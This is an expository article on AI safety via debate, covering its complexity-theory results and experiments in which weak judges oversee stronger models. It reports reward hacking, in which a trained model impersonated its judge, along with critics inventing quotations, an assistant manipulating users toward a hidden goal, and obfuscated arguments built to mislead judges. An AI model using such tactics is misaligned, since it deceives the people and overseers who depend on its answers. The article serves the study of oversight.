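Theorists can restate any problem in PSPACE as asking whether the first player in a game can win whatever moves the second player makes. Alice plays first, Bob plays second, and the judge checks only the final position. If the answer is yes, Alice can always win by playing perfectly, and if it is no, Bob can.

Debate can't settle any problem outside PSPACE, for the same reason an interactive proof can't. Since debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, this gives the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE.

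A single untrusted model can also prove any PSPACE claim, but the verifier in the sum-check protocol had to evaluate a formula at points that described no real deliveries. A debate judge decides only real cases, so the debate theorem holds even when human judgement is an oracle, for example when the last question is whether a lawyer would call a certain clause fair.

### What the theorem assumes

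The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power. For real models, the usual substitute is to assume that one side argues for the truth and is as able as its opponent. In a reply to a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that a stronger debater could make arguments that a weaker one couldn't defend against. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but they may share blind spots, and then neither would object to a fault that both miss.

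The judge also needs evidence that neither side can fake. *AI safety via debate* points out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. When the evidence is available, a second model helps if the first withholds information. For example, if Alice leaves out a signed amendment, Bob can win by producing it.

The judge has to be right about the last point in the debate. One wrong judgement there can decide the whole debate, so a dishonest debater does best by steering towards a point the judge is likely to get wrong. A majority verdict of several judges wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

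### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, across the input and the transcript, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The transcript can be of any length.

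The main upper bound treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with s gates answers the question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be a first gate at which she went wrong, so Bob can always name one, but he can't if her whole list is correct.

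The judge therefore needs at most log s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, that is 43 bits, even though Alice's list fills about 137 gigabytes.

The debaters can treat the judge's computation in the same way. For a PSPACE problem with an n-bit input, that computation takes at most some fixed power of n steps. Alice writes out those steps too, and Bob challenges one of them. The judge reads only O(log n) bits, because the logarithm of a power of n is a multiple of log n.

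The converse is also true. A judge who reads a·log n bits can look in at most n^a places across all possible debates, so a list of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the questions debate can settle with O(log n) bits are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*, which is PSPACE with added hints of polynomial length that depend only on the length of the input.

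The lower bound comes from the same kind of counting. A judge who reads ℓ bits can look in fewer than 2^ℓ different places, even when each choice depends on the bits read so far. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so ℓ must be at least log n, or 20 bits for a million-bit input. A judge who chooses at random and accepts a one-in-three chance of error can read at most about three fewer bits.

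Proving a slightly stronger lower bound would solve an open problem about circuits. Suppose a question in NP were shown to need log n + 6 bits. Since log s + 3 bits are always enough, log s would have to be at least log n + 3, so every circuit for that question would need at least 8n gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, the best lower bound proved for such a question was about 5n. It would therefore have beaten every known result of this kind to show that some question needs 26 bits instead of 20 when its input is a million bits long, and 6 more than log n at every other length.

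The number of bits is a poor measure of the lawyer's effort. Forty of the 43 bits only specify where to look, and a computer can handle those. The lawyer might make just one judgement, which could take her a second or an afternoon. The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and how many bits a judge needs when the debaters' power is limited is an open question.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

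The 2018 theorem can require the honest debater to take exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the simplest version using the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice writes out the whole procedure, including her prediction of every human judgement it requires, such as whether a study has clear flaws. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question.

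The drawback is that Alice has to write her argument in steps that a person can judge. A model may reach an answer quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could follow would be far too long to write. Alice could instead write an outline and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the outline has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 more, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but Bob has to know which step of the outline to dispute.

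Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that an honest debater often can't locate the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument. They ran debates between people on physics questions, and the dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither knows where it is.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but no published method can feasibly find its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob knows at least one of these is false, but being able to reliably tell which would let him factor the number. If Alice keeps halving the range, Bob has to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row.

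Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument of this kind, the debater keeps choosing plausible sub-claims that would support the wrong answer but have an even chance of being true anyway. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

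Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if random checks would find any flaw it had. That requires the argument to be short, or to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. If neither model can find the one unfair clause among 1,000, the lawyer still has to read nearly all of them.

### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give Bob an easier task than finding the flaw. They published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. Each round has three steps.

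1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer. After that, she scores points when Bob's new estimate differs from his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a person's judgement.

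Suppose Alice supports her main claim with 100 sub-claims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim is 99 percent likely to be true. His estimates are consistent, since one false sub-claim makes the main claim false. Alice can't find a sub-claim on which he is far wrong, so she gains almost nothing from her lie.

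The theorem extends this to any dishonest Alice. On average over many questions, Bob can give estimates that she can't tell from the truth, and the extra computing he needs is modest if each claim has only a few sub-claims. With ten sub-claims per round, one factor in the bound exceeds a billion. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy, because constructing it requires the true answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained billion-parameter models to play this game, and the models didn't learn to argue truthfully.

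A truthful Alice can have trouble too. If all 100 sub-claims are true, a dishonest Bob can say that each is 99 percent likely and that the main claim is false, and he will be only slightly wrong about each sub-claim. The protocol therefore works for Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 100-part claim, ρ is 100. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so if her argument is stable, Alice gains more by finally exposing Bob than she lost in earlier rounds.

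An honest model that has only unstable arguments loses, so the protocol sometimes rejects the truth but doesn't reward obfuscation. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that this rules out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that depends on every step. The objection still applies after the correction. Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that many claims rest on enough independent evidence to be stable, but they don't know how often people could find such evidence or recognise that it is independent.

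### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

A simpler protocol replaces the probability estimates with a rule against fragile arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that most published papers on a subject support some statistical assumption.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of choosing a paper she is wrong about. If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him show that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she then loses.

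*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, makes this idea exact. We give each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the sub-claims. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When a conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. If the errors overturn the conclusion and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

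This is the same ρ as in the corrected stability condition. It is at most 1/ε for the ε-robust computations that a single prover can verify with a few human judgements.

Alice must then defend Bob's chosen sub-claim by splitting it in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, Bob exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one chance in 1,024, although the full argument has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, sub-claims at its lowest level. Repeating the debate 1,024 times exposes a lie at least 63 percent of the time, and about 3,070 repetitions raise that to 95 percent. Each repetition ends with one human judgement, so at a minute each, the lawyer would need about 51 hours for 3,070 repetitions.

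Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion. He no longer has to find the flaw, and he doesn't have to be as able as Alice. If he does know where the flaw is, he can go straight to it, and one debate is enough. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins whatever Bob does. The guarantees hold for each question separately, whereas those of prover–estimator debate hold only on average.

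### What a better protocol would need

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on such an argument if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, five levels and a 5 percent chance of error, they need at least 922 questions.

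To see why, suppose Bob and the judge ask m questions. However they choose them, there is some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if changed, and the chance that they ask about any answer in that set is at most m/ρ^d. A dishonest Alice can argue as if those answers hadn't changed, and Bob and the judge will probably not notice.

The 43-bit result is consistent with this, because it counts only what the judge reads and assumes that Bob has already found the error. The new bound also counts Bob's questions. Under the 2023 protocol, the lawyer would have to answer only one question about the 99-paper argument, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion sub-claims.

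The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate did. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists have to relax this assumption to progress further. The proof of IP = PSPACE relies on looking inside the computation, but doing the same for human judgement would require something like its source code, which they consider implausible. Models can learn some patterns in a person's judgement without that code. If Bob knows that a lawyer always objects to unlimited liability, he can go straight to the liability clauses. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow a better protocol.

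*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Bob might exploit the limits of Alice's computing power by testing whether she could know what she claims. If she says that a huge number has no factor in a certain range, he can multiply two large primes of his own and ask her which range contains a factor of the result. He knows the answer, and if she can't find it, her claims about ranges deserve little trust. The test works only for some kinds of sub-claim, because Bob has to invent similar problems whose answers he already knows. That is easy with prime numbers but much harder with a dispute about what a clause means.

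## What experiments with weaker judges have measured

Experimenters have tested debate and consultancy with real models and people. They ask questions whose answers they already know, put the judge at a disadvantage, and count how often the judge chooses correctly.

### Three ways to create the gap

An experimenter can hide a document from the judge, use a weaker model as the judge, or recruit human judges who know little about the subject. Each design satisfies some of the theorems' premises but not others.

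| Design | What the judge lacks | Premise kept | Premise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden document | Evidence | The judge may reason as well as the debaters, as in communication complexity | Both sides have the same input, as in interactive proofs |
| Weaker judge model, nothing hidden | Ability | Both sides have the same input | The judge is right about the last point, as in debate |
| Non-expert people | Knowledge and often ability | Two respondents argue for opposing answers, as in debate | Both sides share a prior, as in the classical agreement theorems |

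Many experiments deliberately drop the assumption that the stronger model is honest by making it act as a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model instead argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people normally use a model.

### The first results

Michael and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about a story they could not read, after hearing arguments from people who could. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which one person argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and consultants. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Language models acting as judges were right 76 percent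 of the time after a debate and 48 percent with no help.

Hiding the story from the judge favoured debate, because a second debater could quote the passages that a consultant left out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), led by Zachary Kenton, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see everything. Carro and colleagues report that, in this study, judges with no information hidden from them did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly. Zhang and colleagues note that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in all three studies, but only when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

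### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. A strong model wrote a solution to a problem and defended it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test.

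The experiments compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, and with a judge who saw only the solution. Judges were scored by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The gains below are in hundredths.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Solved alone: debater, judge | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over solution only |
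|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. For the first pair, the judge scored 0.66 with the solution alone, 0.69 after a consultancy and 0.83 after a debate. In the three pairs with significant gains, debate reduced the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy.

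Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and in the two unsuccessful pairs it was only about as good. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

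The gain depends on the judge's prompt and size. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debater cut it to 3.3, because the larger judge needed less help. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a law, and both unsuccessful pairs used less capable models.

### What further exchanges add

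Almost all the benefit in these debates came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94 to 99 percent of the time. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference to accuracy. This result is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to learn the truth by asking questions, although these judges were models and the tasks had checkable answers.

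In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a model's help outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the experiment in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to be right. The best results may have come from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the extra turns may not have caused the mistakes.

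### Training a model against its judge

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers and did not change during training.

Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them when training was 30 percent complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

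The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a further exchange did help, as letting the first model rebut the critic brought its accuracy almost to the level achieved with the stronger judge and a single critique. However, the critic invented quotations in the debates, and the judge often believed them.

The critic also needed a word limit (at most 150 in these runs), because without one it won almost every time by writing at length. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that language models that judge mathematics are easy to exploit in training, but the answers that fooled its judges were ordinary wrong solutions with no special tricks.

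### Success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the size of the gap. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that uses the Elo scale from chess. They also gave each model two Elo ratings in each of four games, one as the overseer and one as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

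1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in the game therefore wins one time in 11. But a 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating general ability to ratings within the game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
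|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

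The percentages were calculated from the fitted lines, not measured directly in games. They also assume the best number of intermediate steps. In each step, a model oversees a slightly stronger one, and every step has to succeed. The rates fall further as the gap widens. A judge guessing at random would be right in 50 percent of debates, so Debate's much higher rate does not by itself show that oversight works better there than in the other games.

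The flat line for debaters is more encouraging because it means stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. Recchia and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation for the judges' improvement. The questions were equally hard throughout, so better judges may have known more of the answers. The lines also come from models available by early 2025, and extending them to much stronger models is guesswork.

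### Human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But the debate group started ten points lower and finished only about eight points above chance.

Judges were correct more often when they were more confident. Across the debates that people judged, 61.3 percent of verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were correct, but these made up only 27.6 percent of all verdicts.

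Combining separate votes worked better than seeking agreement. The majority vote of a group of people was right 43.1 percent of the time before a debate and 62.5 percent after it. When people discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy didn't change. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority on these panels switched sides 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those in the majority.

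Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of single model judges. With no beliefs planted in the prompt, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not quite significant. Two of these three judges were already right about 85 percent of the time, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

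The way debaters write also affects human verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. Both sides still drew on the same story, but the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. No single technique had a significant effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six test models, so an average debate might show a smaller effect.

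Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so differences between the stories could explain some of the gap.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

A lawyer who uses a good model every day will expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested how this expectation affects people's judgement, using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct, and its initial answers were right on 75 percent of the questions.

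In the first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's own. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model that deceives consistently would not produce such contradictions.

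In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4. Those with the checklist were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI help also averaged 73 percent, and two of them outperformed all 106 freelancers.

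Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Ideal Bayesians can't expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average, so participants either trusted the model too little at first or gave too much weight to evidence that seemed to support its answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. The effect persisted in a later group that received $15 for every correct answer.

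### An adviser who watches the conversation

A weaker model can also help someone who is talking to a stronger one. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with the help of Gemini 3 Flash. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4 percent of the time. The rate fell to 30.4 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, read the conversation and sent the user private warnings.

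The adviser reduced manipulation by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four scenarios. In the hiring scenario, the drop was 19 points and not statistically significant. The adviser also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with an adviser made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often.

In simulations where models played the users, manipulation succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without an adviser, 13.5 percent with an adviser no more capable than the user, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. So an adviser can help without being as capable as the model it watches. Instructing the simulated users to be sceptical also worked well, though several advisers did better. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well, so the exact percentages may not carry over to people.

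The adviser sees only the conversation, so it can warn the lawyer that a model is pressing her to sign, but it can't tell her about an amendment the model has withheld.

### Which predictions the data test

The data are most relevant to debate. The studies with hidden stories support the idea that a second respondent brings out evidence the first one withholds. But the gpt-oss judge stopped checking, and rewritten arguments swayed readers, which shows that real judges don't always assess the deciding point correctly. Debate also failed where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. None of these experiments isolated obfuscated arguments, so they don't show how often such arguments would defeat a trained critic.

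Consultancy gives a rough test of cheap talk, because the consultant's recommendation is randomly assigned and so carries no information. Carro and colleagues' judges learned nothing measurable from consultancy. Judges in the hidden-story experiments did learn from consultants, because the arguments contained evidence as well as a recommendation.

These experiments leave the agreement theorems largely untested. Recchia and colleagues recorded people's probabilities before and after they consulted a model, but the person and the model did not exchange estimates round by round. A direct test would have both report a probability after every message. It would count the messages until they agreed and compare the probability they settled on with the one they would have reached by pooling their information. The studies also didn't measure how many bits the judge needed, so they don't test the lower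 bounds from communication complexity.

The judges also relied on their own assessment of the arguments, not on random challenges like those that protect a verifier in an interactive proof. The tests by Guan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues came closer to using such challenges, but neither tested a human judge against a lying model.
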